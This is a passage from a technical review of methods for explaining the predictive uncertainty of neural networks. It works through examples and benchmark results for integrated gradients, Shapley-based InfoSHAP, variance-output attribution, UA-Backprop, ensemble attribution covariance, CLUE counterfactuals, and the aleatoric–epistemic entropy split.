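The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. In the example, $x_3$ never changes the variance, so only the order of $x_1$ and $x_2$ matters. If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the variance from 1 to 2, and $x_2$ then raises it to 3. If $x_2$ comes first, the variance stays at 1 because $x_1x_2$ is still 0, and $x_1$ then raises it to 3. On average, $x_1$ contributes 1.5 and $x_2$ contributes 0.5. The number of feature sets doubles with every added feature, so KernelSHAP approximates these average contributions by fitting a weighted linear model to the outputs for a sample of the sets.

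Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial U\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, every feature in the example equals $\alpha$. The slope of the variance is $2\alpha + \alpha = 3\alpha$ for $x_1$, $\alpha$ for $x_2$ and 0 for $x_3$. Their averages over the path are 1.5, 0.5 and 0, the same as the Shapley values. The plain gradient at the input is 3, 1 and 0, which adds up to twice the actual difference in variance.

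Both methods attribute the whole difference of 4 in the mean to $x_3$. An explanation of the prediction would therefore highlight only $x_3$, the one feature that does not affect the uncertainty.

The two methods agree here because both split the product $x_1x_2$ equally. If the last term were $x_1^2x_2$, the Shapley values would still be 1.5 and 0.5, but integrated gradients would give about 1.67 and 0.33. Neither answer is wrong, because completeness fixes only the total, and each method makes its own assumptions about how to divide it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

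The baseline matters just as much. Integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i - x_i'$, so a feature that equals its baseline gets zero attribution, however much it affects the uncertainty. If the baseline in the example is $(1, 0, 0)$, the difference in variance is 1 and all of it is attributed to $x_2$, so the share of $x_1$ falls from three quarters to zero. Shapley values with a single fixed baseline change in the same way.

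This is a serious flaw for the digit that could be a 4 or a 9. MNIST digits are white on black, so a black image is an obvious baseline. But the gap at the top of the digit, which causes the uncertainty, is also black and therefore gets no attribution. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023) used a white baseline when they tested integrated gradients in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*. The gap can then receive attribution, but fully white strokes can't.

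The baseline should also be an input about which the network is confident. Wang and colleagues point out that integrated gradients divides up the full uncertainty only if the network has no uncertainty about the baseline. If the entropy is 0.9 bits for the digit and 0.8 bits for a black baseline image, for example, the attributions account for only the 0.1-bit difference.

The straight path used by integrated gradients passes through images unlike those the network saw in training. Between a black image and a digit, these are faint copies of the digit, and between two digits, they are blends of both. This is probably a bigger problem for uncertainty than for predictions, because epistemic uncertainty tends to grow away from the training data. Suppose the uncertainty is 0 at the baseline, rises to 0.9 halfway and falls to 0.3 at the input. The attributions must add up to 0.3, but if one feature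 caused most of the rise and another most of the fall, the intermediate images will give them large attributions with opposite signs. Some variants use a different path. Blur IG starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, and other methods follow a path through a generative model's latent space.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs no such path, starts with the value of an output and passes it backward through the network, layer by layer, giving each neuron a share according to its contribution. If the output is 2 and two neurons contribute to it in the ratio 3 to 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5, and the method then divides each share among the neurons in the layer below. Because the result depends on the network's internal structure, two networks that compute the same variance can get different attributions. The three-feature example therefore has no single answer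 under this method.

Wang and colleagues say that relevance propagation has no direct extension to uncertainty. It explains an output's value, while they want to explain its variation, and it often requires architectures that rule out the entropy and the softmax (the function that turns raw class scores into probabilities). This objection is fair for entropy scores but weaker for a regression network that outputs its variance directly.

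### Adding a variance output

In VFA, Iversen and colleagues add a column of random weights to the last layer of an ordinary single-output regression network. This creates a second output, which they train to estimate the variance. The change is small enough to apply to an already trained network. Averaging the absolute attributions of the variance over many inputs shows which features matter most for the noise overall.

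No dataset lists the correct variance for each input, so the network has to learn it from its own errors. It does this by minimising the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for one example is, up to constants,

$$\ell = \log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the true value $y$ is 2 away from the predicted mean, so the squared error is 4. The loss is 4 with a predicted variance of 1, about 2.39 with a variance of 4, and about 3.02 with a variance of 16. It is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. The network can't fit a separate variance to every example unless it overfits, so its predicted variance should approach the average squared error for similar inputs.

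Training the mean and variance outputs together from the start can leave the mean poorly fitted in some regions. The slope of the loss with respect to the mean is $2(\mu - y)/\sigma^2$, so for the same error, the slope is one-sixteenth as large when the predicted variance is 16 as when it is 1. If the network predicts a high variance for a region early on, its predictions there hardly improve. The errors stay large, which makes the high variance seem correct.

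*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) identifies this dependence on the predicted variance as the main cause of the problem. It proposes multiplying each example's loss by the predicted variance raised to a power $\beta$. If this factor is treated as a constant and $\beta$ is 1, the variance cancels and the mean is trained as it would be with squared error. Iversen and colleagues take a simpler approach, training the network on squared error first and then switching to the likelihood, by which point the mean fits reasonably well and more of the remaining error is noise.

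The Gaussian distribution suits this purpose because its variance can change independently of its mean. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so explaining one also explains the other. Two-class classification has a similar coupling, as the gradient formula for the entropy showed. For that case, Iversen and colleagues suggest explaining the entropy or working with the network's raw class scores.

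An explanation of the variance output can be no better than the variance estimate. Suppose the noise is the same everywhere, but the network has not learned how one feature affects the mean. Its errors are then larger for some values of that feature, so the variance output rises there. VFA therefore identifies the feature as a source of noise, which accurately reflects the network's variance output but is wrong about the data.

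The loss doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty either, because epistemic uncertainty is a property of the model and not of the data (*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, 2017). An unfamiliar input can therefore have a low predicted variance. In practice, though, according to *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022), current methods that predict an input-dependent variance combine both kinds of uncertainty in it, and fitting the variance can make the predicted means worse.

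Iversen and colleagues checked that their models' variances were well calibrated (that they matched the size of the actual errors) before interpreting any explanation, and anyone using VFA should do the same. In their own benchmark, VFA identified the sources of noise better in most cases than CLUE and InfoSHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

One can also explain disagreement between the members of an ensemble through the covariance of their attributions. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) reports that this kind of approach is substantially more faithful than applying standard explainers directly to the uncertainty.

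### Shapley values for entropy

InfoSHAP (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, 2023) changes the payoff of the Shapley game from the predicted value to the conditional entropy of the target, which is its entropy once some of the features are known. The paper motivates this change with a target whose mean is $X$ and whose standard deviation is $Z$. Ordinary Shapley values attribute the prediction entirely to $X$, although $Z$ determines how far the prediction is likely to be off.

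There are two ways to define this payoff when only the features in $S$ are known:

$$v_H(S) = H(Y \mid x_S), \qquad v_{H^*}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(Y \mid X) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big]$$

The payoff $v_H$ is the entropy of a prediction that uses only the known features. The payoff $v_{H^*}$ is the average entropy of the full predictions made by filling in the missing features in many plausible ways.

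Suppose the gap that distinguishes a 4 from a 9 is hidden. In half of the plausible completions the gap is closed and the model is certain of a 9, and in the other half it is open and the model is certain of a 4. The two classes are equally likely, so $v_H$ is 1 bit, but every completed image has an entropy of 0, so $v_{H^*}$ is 0. Revealing a closed gap lowers $v_H$ by 1 bit and leaves $v_{H^*}$ unchanged. Attribution with $v_H$ therefore gives the gap credit for making the digit recognisable, while $v_{H^*}$ measures only the uncertainty that remains when the whole image is visible.

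Watson and colleagues use $v_{H^*}$ in all their experiments because they want to explain the model's entropy rather than the information in each feature. It is also more practical because it needs only one trained model. The attributions add up to the entropy at the input minus the average entropy over all inputs. They therefore explain why the model is more uncertain than usual about an input, and for a typical input they add up to roughly zero. The same approach works for the aleatoric or epistemic part of the entropy if an ensemble or similar method can estimate that part.

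One test of the method used pairs of digits that people often confuse, such as 4 and 9. The upper loop of a 9 reduced the epistemic uncertainty, and the odd angle and small lower loop of an 8 increased it. In a classifier of film reviews, much of the entropy for one uncertain review came from the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained." These attributions look reasonable, but the examples are hand-picked and nobody knows the correct attributions for them.

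Tests with a known answer are more convincing. Watson and colleagues added slight noise to one random feature of the test inputs in four classification datasets, and that feature then received large positive or negative attributions. They also built a ten-feature regression problem in which the first five features determine the noise and the other five determine the mean.

Regression requires an extra step, because an ordinary model predicts only the mean. InfoSHAP computes the residuals (the differences between the true and predicted values), fits a second model to the logarithm of the squared residuals, and explains that model. On the problem with ten features, the attributions of the features that had no effect on the noise clustered around zero. When half of the input values were missing, the second model still ranked the features better than chance, scoring 0.68, where guessing scores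 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Shapley values for the logarithm of the variance correspond to factors that multiply the baseline variance. In the three-feature example, these values are about 0.90 for $x_1$ and 0.20 for $x_2$. Exponentiating them gives factors of about 2.45 and 1.22, which together raise the variance from its baseline of 1 to 3.

The second model makes the method usable with any regression model, even one that reports no uncertainty. But InfoSHAP's regression variant explains the second model's estimate of where the network makes errors, not any variance the network itself reports. The second model should learn from residuals on data the network has not seen, because a network that has memorised its training data has almost no error there, and those residuals would understate its errors on new data.

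### What does it mean to remove a feature?

Computing Shapley values requires the network's output when some features are missing, but a network normally needs all its features. The three-feature example replaced missing values with zeros, but one can also draw them from the data. The marginal approach draws them without regard to the features that are present, while the conditional approach draws only values consistent with those features.

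The choice can change the explanation completely. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both 0 in half of the data and both 1 in the other half. Let $x_2$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of them. The average variance is then 1.75, so there is a difference of 1.25 to explain at the input $(1, 1, 1)$.

| Missing features | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.00 |
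| Marginal | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Conditional | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.25 |

The marginal approach evaluates inputs such as $(1, 0, 0)$, where $x_1$ and $x_3$ differ, which never happens in the data. This is harmless when the variance is an exact formula. But a real network's output for such an input may be arbitrary, and its epistemic uncertainty may be high just because the combination is impossible. For example, a loan model might have to process a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment, and the resulting uncertainty would affect the explanation for an ordinary applicant.

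The conditional approach avoids impossible inputs, but it gives $x_3$ a third of the credit, although the variance formula doesn't contain $x_3$. This happens because knowing $x_3$ reveals $x_1$, which makes $x_3$ informative about the noise. This attribution may be useful to someone studying the data, but it is misleading as an account of what the network's uncertainty depends on.

Conditional removal also weakens the main practical argument for attribution, because filling in the missing features realistically requires a model of how the features depend on one another. CLUE's VAE provides this kind of model. Watson and colleagues compared several ways of filling in features on simulated data with four correlated inputs. No approach was best in every case, but those that took the correlations into account tended to do better when the correlations were strong. Watson and colleagues leave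 the choice to the user and advise caution when a model has to process off-manifold inputs.

### Passing the uncertainty back through an ensemble

Wang and colleagues designed their own backward pass for classifiers, called UA-Backprop, because they found the standard tools inadequate for uncertainty. Uncertainty scores are often small, so their gradients can almost vanish, and the resulting maps consist of scattered pixels. Their method explains the total, aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble in four steps:

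1. Split the uncertainty among the classes. Entropy is a sum with one term per class, so each class gets its own term.
2. In each member, divide every class's share among the raw class scores. Most of it goes to the score of the same class.
3. For each class score, make a map of the pixels that influence it, using an existing gradient method. Remove the signs and rescale the map so that its values add up to 1.
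4. Multiply each map by the uncertainty of its class score, add up the maps for each member and average over the members.

The ensemble from the first section whose members output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) has an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.53 bits, so each class gets about 0.27 bits. In step 2, a setting called the temperature controls how much of each class's share goes to other class scores. With the value Wang and colleagues use for colour images, a member that outputs (0.5, 0.5) would pass about 86% of a class's share to that class's own score.

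The pixels' attributions add up to the whole uncertainty by construction, without a baseline. Wang and colleagues present this as the completeness property, but it is a much weaker guarantee than it seems. Step 3 rescales each map to add up to 1, so even a map that gave all pixels equal importance would have this property. The rescaling also gives every pixel a positive share, including any that the network ignores.

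A more basic problem is that the maps in step 3 show what influences the class scores, not what influences the uncertainty. For example, the stem of the ambiguous digit may raise the scores of "4" and "9" equally, which would leave the probabilities, and therefore the uncertainty, unchanged. The stem would still appear in both maps, and the two effects can't cancel because neither map has signs.

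Wang and colleagues require all attributions to be positive, arguing that features are always imperfect and so add to the uncertainty unless they are irrelevant. Shapley values can be negative, as with the loop that made a 9 easier to recognise. In the three-feature example, changing $x_2$ to −1 gives Shapley values of 0.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$. A method with only positive values can't show that $x_2$ now offsets the noise from $x_1$.

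Despite these weaknesses, UA-Backprop did fairly well in practice. Wang and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on MNIST and three sets of small colour photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers in SVHN. For the most uncertain images, they blurred the pixels with the highest attributions and measured how far the epistemic uncertainty fell. The table shows the largest reduction from blurring up to 5% of the pixels, as the median over the images.

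| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-Backprop | 85% | 85% | 30% | 76% |
| Integrated gradients | 73% | 83% | 27% | 77% |
| Blur IG | 52% | 97% | 32% | 90% |
| CLUE | 87% | 63% | 15% | 35% |

UA-Backprop had the best average over this test and a second one limited to 2% of the pixels, but it came first in only one of the eight comparisons. Blur IG was better on all three sets of photographs at 5% but much worse on MNIST. CLUE did well on MNIST but poorly on photographs, which are harder for a VAE to generate convincingly. UA-Backprop took 0.34 seconds for an MNIST image, compared with 6.93 seconds for CLUE.

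A high score in the blurring test does not prove that a map identifies the cause of the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues chose the blur strength that minimised the uncertainty for each image, and blurring can create unrealistic images about which the network happens to be confident.

In their other test, they replaced a 10-by-10-pixel square in each photograph with the corresponding square from a training image, so the correct location was known. They kept the 200 images whose uncertainty rose most and used each method to locate the square. UA-Backprop's box overlapped the square by more than half (the shared area divided by the combined area) in 37.5% of the CIFAR-100 images, compared with 18% for CLUE. It succeeded in 28.5% of the CIFAR-10 images, level with a standard gradient method called FullGrad, and in only 12.4% of the SVHN images. No method did better on any of the three datasets,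 so even the best maps failed to locate the altered square in most images.

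## Can the explanations separate noisy data from missing training data?

An explanation of uncertainty can't be more specific than the score it explains. If that score is the total entropy, the explanation shows which parts of the input make the network unsure, but not whether more training data would help. Separating noisy data from missing training data requires explaining the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the uncertainty individually, which only some methods can do.

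| Method | Score it explains | Noisy data | Missing training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | Any differentiable score | Yes | Yes, given an ensemble or Bayesian network |
| VFA | Variance output of a regression network | Yes | No |
| Attribution covariance | Variance of the members' predictions | No | Yes |
| UA-Backprop | Total entropy or either part | Yes | Yes |
| InfoSHAP | Total entropy or either part | Yes | Yes, given an ensemble or similar method |

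CLUE can search for an input that lowers only one part of the uncertainty, but the network may still be uncertain about the input it finds. For the ensemble whose members output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for the classes "4" and "9", a search that lowers only the epistemic part could stop at an image for which both members output (0.5, 0.5). The members now agree, so the epistemic part is 0, but the total is still 1 bit. A search that lowers only the aleatoric part could stop at an image for which one member is certain of a 4 and the other is certain of a 9, and the total is again 1 bit. It therefore seems safer to minimise the total, as Antorán and colleagues did in their main experiments, and then report how far each part fell.

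VFA explains only aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance output it relies on is hard to train. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, name overfitting of the variance as one of the main difficulties. They instead fit the variance after training the network, using its intermediate layers and data held out from training, which resembles the precaution for InfoSHAP's second model. This should give VFA a better estimate of the noise to explain, but it doesn't help VFA explain uncertainty from missing training data.

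### Explaining disagreement with a covariance matrix

Attribution covariance explains the part that VFA leaves out, the disagreement between the members of an ensemble. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*. It starts from ordinary attributions of each member's prediction. Suppose there are $M$ members, member $m$ predicts $y_m$, and feature $i$ gets the attribution $e_{m,i}$. If the attributions add up to the prediction, then each member's deviation from the average prediction $\bar y$ is a sum of deviations in the attributions:

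$$y_m - \bar y = \sum_i \big(e_{m,i} - \bar e_i\big)$$

Here $\bar e_i$ is the average attribution of feature $i$ over the members. Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(y_m-\bar y)^2 = \sum_i\sum_j C_{ij}, \qquad C_{ij} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (e_{m,i}-\bar e_i)(e_{m,j}-\bar e_j)$$

The left side is the variance of the predictions, and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the attributions. The variance therefore equals the sum of all the entries of $C$. A diagonal entry measures how much the members disagree about one feature. An off-diagonal entry is positive if their disagreements about two features reinforce each other and negative if they cancel out.

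Suppose one member gives two features the attributions (2, −1), and another gives them (−1, 2). Both members predict 1, so the variance is 0. The average attribution of each feature is 0.5, every attribution is 1.5 away from its average, and the matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2.25 & -2.25 \\ -2.25 & 2.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The four entries add up to 0, as they should. But a heat map needs one number per feature, which can come from adding up each row or from keeping only the diagonal. The row sums are 0 for both features. The diagonal entries are both 2.25, so they indicate uncertainty where the predictions agree. The diagonal can also understate uncertainty. If the attributions are (2, 2) and (0, 0), the members predict 4 and 0, and the variance is 4, but the diagonal entries add up to only 2.

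In the first case, the diagonal does contain some useful information about the ensemble. The members agree only because their differences on the two features cancel. Without the first feature's contribution, they would predict −1 and 2, and the variance would be 2.25. But this doesn't explain how uncertain the prediction is. Diagonal entries, like UA-Backprop's attributions, also can't be negative.

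The derivation requires the attributions to add up to the prediction, but with integrated gradients they add up to the difference between the predictions for the input and the baseline. If two members predict 10 and 14 for the input and 8 and 12 for the baseline, both differences are 2, so the entries of $C$ add up to 0 even though the predictions have a variance of 4. The baseline should therefore be an input on which the members agree. Schiller and Chiaburu point out that the method also fails with explainers that rely on random sampling, such as LIME. Even identical members would get slightly different attributions, and this variation would appear on the diagonal of $C$ as uncertainty.

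As with other attributions, a feature at its baseline value (or at zero, for relevance propagation) gets no share, however much the members disagree about it. Researchers often rescale features so that zero is the average, which makes every average value disappear from the explanation. In one experiment, Bley and colleagues avoided this by replacing each input $x$ with the four inputs $1-x$, $1+x$, $2-x$ and $2+x$, which can't all be zero.

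### How the covariance method performed

Bley and colleagues compared the method with others on seven regression datasets, using ensembles of ten networks. For the 100 test inputs with the highest variance, they removed features in order of attribution, filled in plausible values and recorded how fast the variance fell. The score is the area under the variance curve, so lower is better. They repeated the test with dropout, which creates variants of one network by switching off random neurons. The table gives averages over the datasets.

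| Method | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of relevance propagation, diagonal only | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| Covariance of relevance propagation, row sums | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| Relevance propagation applied to the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.482 | 0.510 |

The diagonal had the best average in both tests, but for the ensembles it beat relevance propagation applied directly to the variance by only about 7%. On one dataset, sampled Shapley values did better than either version of the covariance method.

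The diagonal beat the row sums even though it ignores the interactions. Bley and colleagues suggest that interactions are hard to assign to single features and only hold close to the original input, so they become unreliable as more features are removed. The choice of inputs probably matters too. The test used only inputs on which the members disagreed strongly, which excluded inputs like the first example, where the diagonal indicates uncertainty that isn't there.

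A second experiment used a known gap in the training data. Bley and colleagues trained five networks to classify photographs of celebrities as male or female, leaving out everyone with eyeglasses. They then trained a copy of the ensemble further on the omitted photographs, which raised its accuracy from 97.9% to 98.2%. For the explanations, they chose the 100 test images with glasses whose uncertainty had fallen most. Before the extra training, the diagonal attributions identified the glasses as a main source of uncertainty, and afterwards much less of the uncertainty fell on them. An experiment with hats gave the same result. The choice of images guaranteed that the uncertainty would fall, but it did not guarantee that the attributions would land on the glasses, so this is good evidence that the method can find an unfamiliar feature. (Schiller and Chiaburu have since turned a similar idea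 into a metric called conveyance, which checks whether added epistemic uncertainty reaches the attributions.)

The third experiment is harder to interpret. Bley and colleagues trained ten networks on German electricity prices from 2019 to forecast the next day's prices, and used the variance of the forecasts to model price volatility. In February 2020, a storm caused extremely high wind power generation. The explanations for those days linked the uncertainty to high renewable production, and the off-diagonal entries showed strong interactions around midnight between high production and low demand. This suggested that the difference between demand and renewable production drove the uncertainty. Over the whole month, uncertainty was higher when this difference was smaller.

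The off-diagonal entries were useful here because they led to a hypothesis about two features together. But disagreement between the networks doesn't show that the prices were volatile. Storms like this one may have been rare in 2019, in which case more years of training data would have made the networks agree without making the prices any less volatile. The explanation can't distinguish volatile prices from missing training data, because it covers only the disagreement.

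### An experiment with removed digits

Antorán and colleagues also created a gap in the training data and tested whether CLUE helped people notice its effects. They kept only the 4s, 7s and 9s of MNIST and picked out forty training images of a 7 with a dash across its stem. They found the twelve 7s most similar to each of these and deleted all 520 images. They did the same for 4s with a closed, triangular top. They removed nothing from the test set. A Bayesian network trained on the remaining images had high epistemic uncertainty about dashed 7s and closed 4s.

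Ten graduate students with experience in machine learning then tried to predict when the network would be uncertain. They saw five example images, each labelled as above or below a threshold for the network's uncertainty, and answered ten questions about new images. Half the students saw only the labelled examples. The other half also saw a CLUE counterfactual beside each uncertain example, showing how the image could change to bring the uncertainty below the threshold. The students without counterfactuals classified 67% of the new images correctly, and those with them classified 88%.

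This is a large difference, about ten more correct answers out of 50, but with five people in each group, one or two unusually good or bad students could account for much of it. The comparison group had no explanation, so the study doesn't show whether a heat map would have helped just as much. Students also only had to predict whether the network would be uncertain. They could learn that dashes go with uncertainty, and answer correctly, without knowing whether dashed 7s were rare in the training data or common but inconsistently labelled. The experiment therefore supports CLUE as a way to find features that cause epistemic uncertainty, but it doesn't test whether people can tell from a counterfactual which kind of uncertainty is present.

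### From an unusual feature to missing examples

In both experiments, the researchers knew what was missing from the training data, but an ordinary user doesn't. Both families of methods identify features of the input, not missing training examples. For a dashed 7, an attribution method should highlight the dash and CLUE should remove it. The user then has to infer that the training data contained too few dashed 7s.

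If the network is uncertain about a dashed 7, the better remedy is to add dashed 7s to the training data. A counterfactual might instead suggest cleaning up the inputs, because it shows that the network would be confident if the dash were gone. This problem doesn't arise in the same way with aleatoric uncertainty, because if a smudge hides part of a digit, an image without the smudge is what one would want.

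Sometimes the training data lacks a combination of features. A network may have seen many people with hats and many with glasses, but hardly anyone with both. A heat map that highlights the hat and the glasses would suggest collecting more examples of each, which might not help. The off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix could show that the two features matter together, but the heat map uses only the diagonal.

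When the whole input is unfamiliar, there may be no useful feature to name. CLUE's nearest realistic counterpart to a picture of a letter, for example, would be some digit. Almost everything about the image may have changed, so the reader learns little except that the original wasn't a digit. Zhu and colleagues show a similar failure with ordinary counterfactuals. They took the MNIST test image with the highest epistemic uncertainty and looked up the nearest training image with a different label. They found that the training image gave no meaningful insight, which supports their policy of rejecting explanations where epistemic uncertainty is high. The policy seems right for wholly unfamiliar inputs, but the experiment with the removed 7s suggests that an explanation is still worth giving for a familiar digit with one unfamiliar stroke.

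### Does the entropy split measure the right things?

Explaining each part separately is useful only if the parts correspond to noise and to missing knowledge. Researchers disagree about whether the usual entropy measures (the members' average entropy and the mutual information) meet this condition.

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) argues for using average entropy to measure noise in the data. If we knew the correct weights, no epistemic uncertainty would remain, and the entropy of that network's prediction would be a natural measure of the noise. Since we don't know them, we average the entropy over all plausible sets of weights.

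Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object that this average depends on what the model has yet to learn. Their main example is a model with no information about which of two classes an input belongs to, so that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible for the first class. The measures give 0.72 bits of aleatoric and only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty, although one would expect all of it to be epistemic.

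The same thing happens in a small ensemble. Suppose five members give the first class probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The average entropy of the members is about 0.74 bits, which leaves only 0.26 bits for the epistemic part. Most of the uncertainty therefore appears to be noise, even though the members disagree widely.

The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit only when half of the ensemble members assign probability 1 to one class and the other half assign probability 1 to the other. Every member's prediction then implies that the label is unambiguous, so this ensemble arguably reflects less ignorance than one whose predicted probabilities are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between predictions more than ignorance.

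They also point out that the epistemic part can change when the gap between the members' probabilities doesn't. Two members with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 have about 0.17 bits of epistemic uncertainty, while two with 0.3 and 0.7 have about 0.12 bits, although the gap is 0.4 in both cases. A CLUE search that minimises mutual information could therefore reduce it without bringing the members' probabilities any closer together. One could reply that 0.95 and 0.55 really are further apart than 0.7 and 0.3, because 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 and 0.55 is close to a coin toss. Whether this behaviour is a flaw depends on what the measure is meant to capture.

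A more basic objection is that the epistemic and aleatoric parts may not add up to the total uncertainty. Before any training, an ideal measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. If that maximum is 1 bit for both, subtracting one from the other leaves zero for the aleatoric part, even when the data are noisy. Wimmer and colleagues argue that the difference between ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty could at best be a lower bound on the true noise.

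Their experiments suggest that this matters in practice. They trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the data. The true noise in the data doesn't depend on how many examples are used, but in three out of four cases the aleatoric estimate began too high and fell as the training set grew, most visibly on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. When they reduced the resolution of the images, the aleatoric estimate rose as expected, but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low, even at 3 by 3 pixels, where accuracy had collapsed.

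The result also depended on how they approximated the Bayesian network. They compared ensembles with the Laplace approximation, which trains one network and places a bell-shaped distribution around its weights. Both learned to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones and were then given rectangles increasingly close to squares. For these ambiguous shapes, the ensemble classified most of the uncertainty as aleatoric, while the Laplace approximation classified most of it as epistemic. An explanation of "the epistemic uncertainty" could therefore describe quite different things for two models trained on the same task.

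For someone deciding whether to collect more data, the most harmful error would be to mistake missing knowledge for noise. If the aleatoric estimate falls as the training set grows, an explanation of that estimate partly reflects missing data, and the user may wrongly conclude that more data won't help. A small epistemic estimate is weak evidence that the training data are sufficient, although a large one is still good evidence that the ensemble members disagree and that suitable data could resolve the disagreement.

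The variance measures for regression avoid one of these problems, because shifting all the predictions by the same amount leaves their variance unchanged. But they also measure only disagreement among members. If all members make the same wrong prediction for an unfamiliar input, there is no variance for the covariance method to explain.

Wimmer and colleagues don't dispute the mathematics of the split, and they found that total uncertainty behaved fairly sensibly. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) mentions their criticism but still describes the entropy-based approach as arguably the most common.

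### Using the split to choose an explanation

Zhu and colleagues use the two parts of the uncertainty to choose how to explain a prediction, instead of explaining the parts themselves. For inputs they don't reject, they give the user a counterfactual if the aleatoric uncertainty is high and a feature attribution if it is low. They reason that high aleatoric uncertainty usually occurs where examples of different classes lie close together. In these regions, a small change to the input is enough to produce a counterfactual, while attributions tend to be unstable.

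They tested this on ten tabular datasets with three ways of splitting the uncertainty: the entropy measures, a measure based on the distance to the centre of each class, and one based on the labels of the nearest training examples. With the nearest-neighbour measure, higher aleatoric uncertainty went with closer counterfactuals on all ten datasets, with rank correlations between −0.45 and −0.89. These correlations are less impressive than they look because the measure and the counterfactuals are closely related by construction. The measure is high when nearby examples have different labels, and the counterfactual is the nearest training example with a different label. With the entropy measures, which don't have this overlap, the correlations were weaker, and on two datasets they had the wrong sign.

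The results for attributions also depended on the uncertainty measure. Zhu and colleagues recorded how much the Shapley values changed when they altered the input slightly. Higher aleatoric uncertainty mostly went with less stable attributions. If a measure separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, this relationship should become stronger when the 30% of inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty are left out. With the nearest-neighbour measure, it became stronger on eight of the ten datasets, and on a wine dataset the correlation went from −0.31 to 0.52. With the entropy measures, it became stronger on four datasets and weaker on five. The entropy results fit the criticism by Wimmer and colleagues, but they could also reflect the random forests from which Zhu and colleagues computed the entropies.

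Zhu and colleagues base their case for withholding explanations partly on single examples. One is the sample with the highest epistemic uncertainty in a dataset of glass samples. Barium content and refractive index ranked highest by Shapley value for its prediction, and the sample was far from the training data on both features. They take this as a reason to reject the explanation, but a user who wanted to know why the model was uncertain might have found these two features informative.

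### Uncertainty from hidden features

A third source of uncertainty is missing information about the input itself. Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, separate it from noise in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent's return is the total reward it goes on to collect. They compute Shapley values, so they need to know how uncertain the return is when the agent sees only a set $C$ of the features. For an action $a$ they split the variance of the return $G$ as follows:

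$$\mathrm{Var}(G \mid o_C, a) = \mathrm{Var}\big(Q(O,a)\mid o_C\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G\mid O,a)\mid o_C\big]$$

Here $o_C$ stands for the visible features, $O$ for the complete observation and $Q$ for the expected return. The first term on the right is the observational uncertainty, which comes from the hidden features. The second is the inherent uncertainty, which remains even when the agent sees everything, for example because its opponent moves at random.

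Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and half of the board is hidden. If the visible half is consistent with two equally likely boards, one a sure win and the other a sure loss, the variance is 1 and all of it is observational, because seeing the hidden half would remove it. If each board instead has an equal chance of a win or a loss, the variance is also 1, but all of it is inherent and would remain even if the whole board were visible.

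EXPOSURE uses one network both to choose actions and to produce explanations. During training, the network fills in randomly hidden features, so it learns which complete boards are plausible. Farhadyar and colleagues also explain how uncertain the network is about the hidden features themselves, whether or not they affect the return.

Farhadyar and colleagues tested the method on tic-tac-toe and a 4-by-4 version of Minesweeper, games small enough that the correct Shapley values can be computed. For inherent uncertainty, the rank correlations with the correct values were 0.69 and 0.85 against two kinds of tic-tac-toe opponent and 0.82 in Minesweeper. The better of two simpler methods reached 0.57, 0.65 and 0.68 in the same three tests. These correlations show that the method ranks the features in roughly the right order, but the estimated amounts of uncertainty could still be wrong, as the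 researchers acknowledge.

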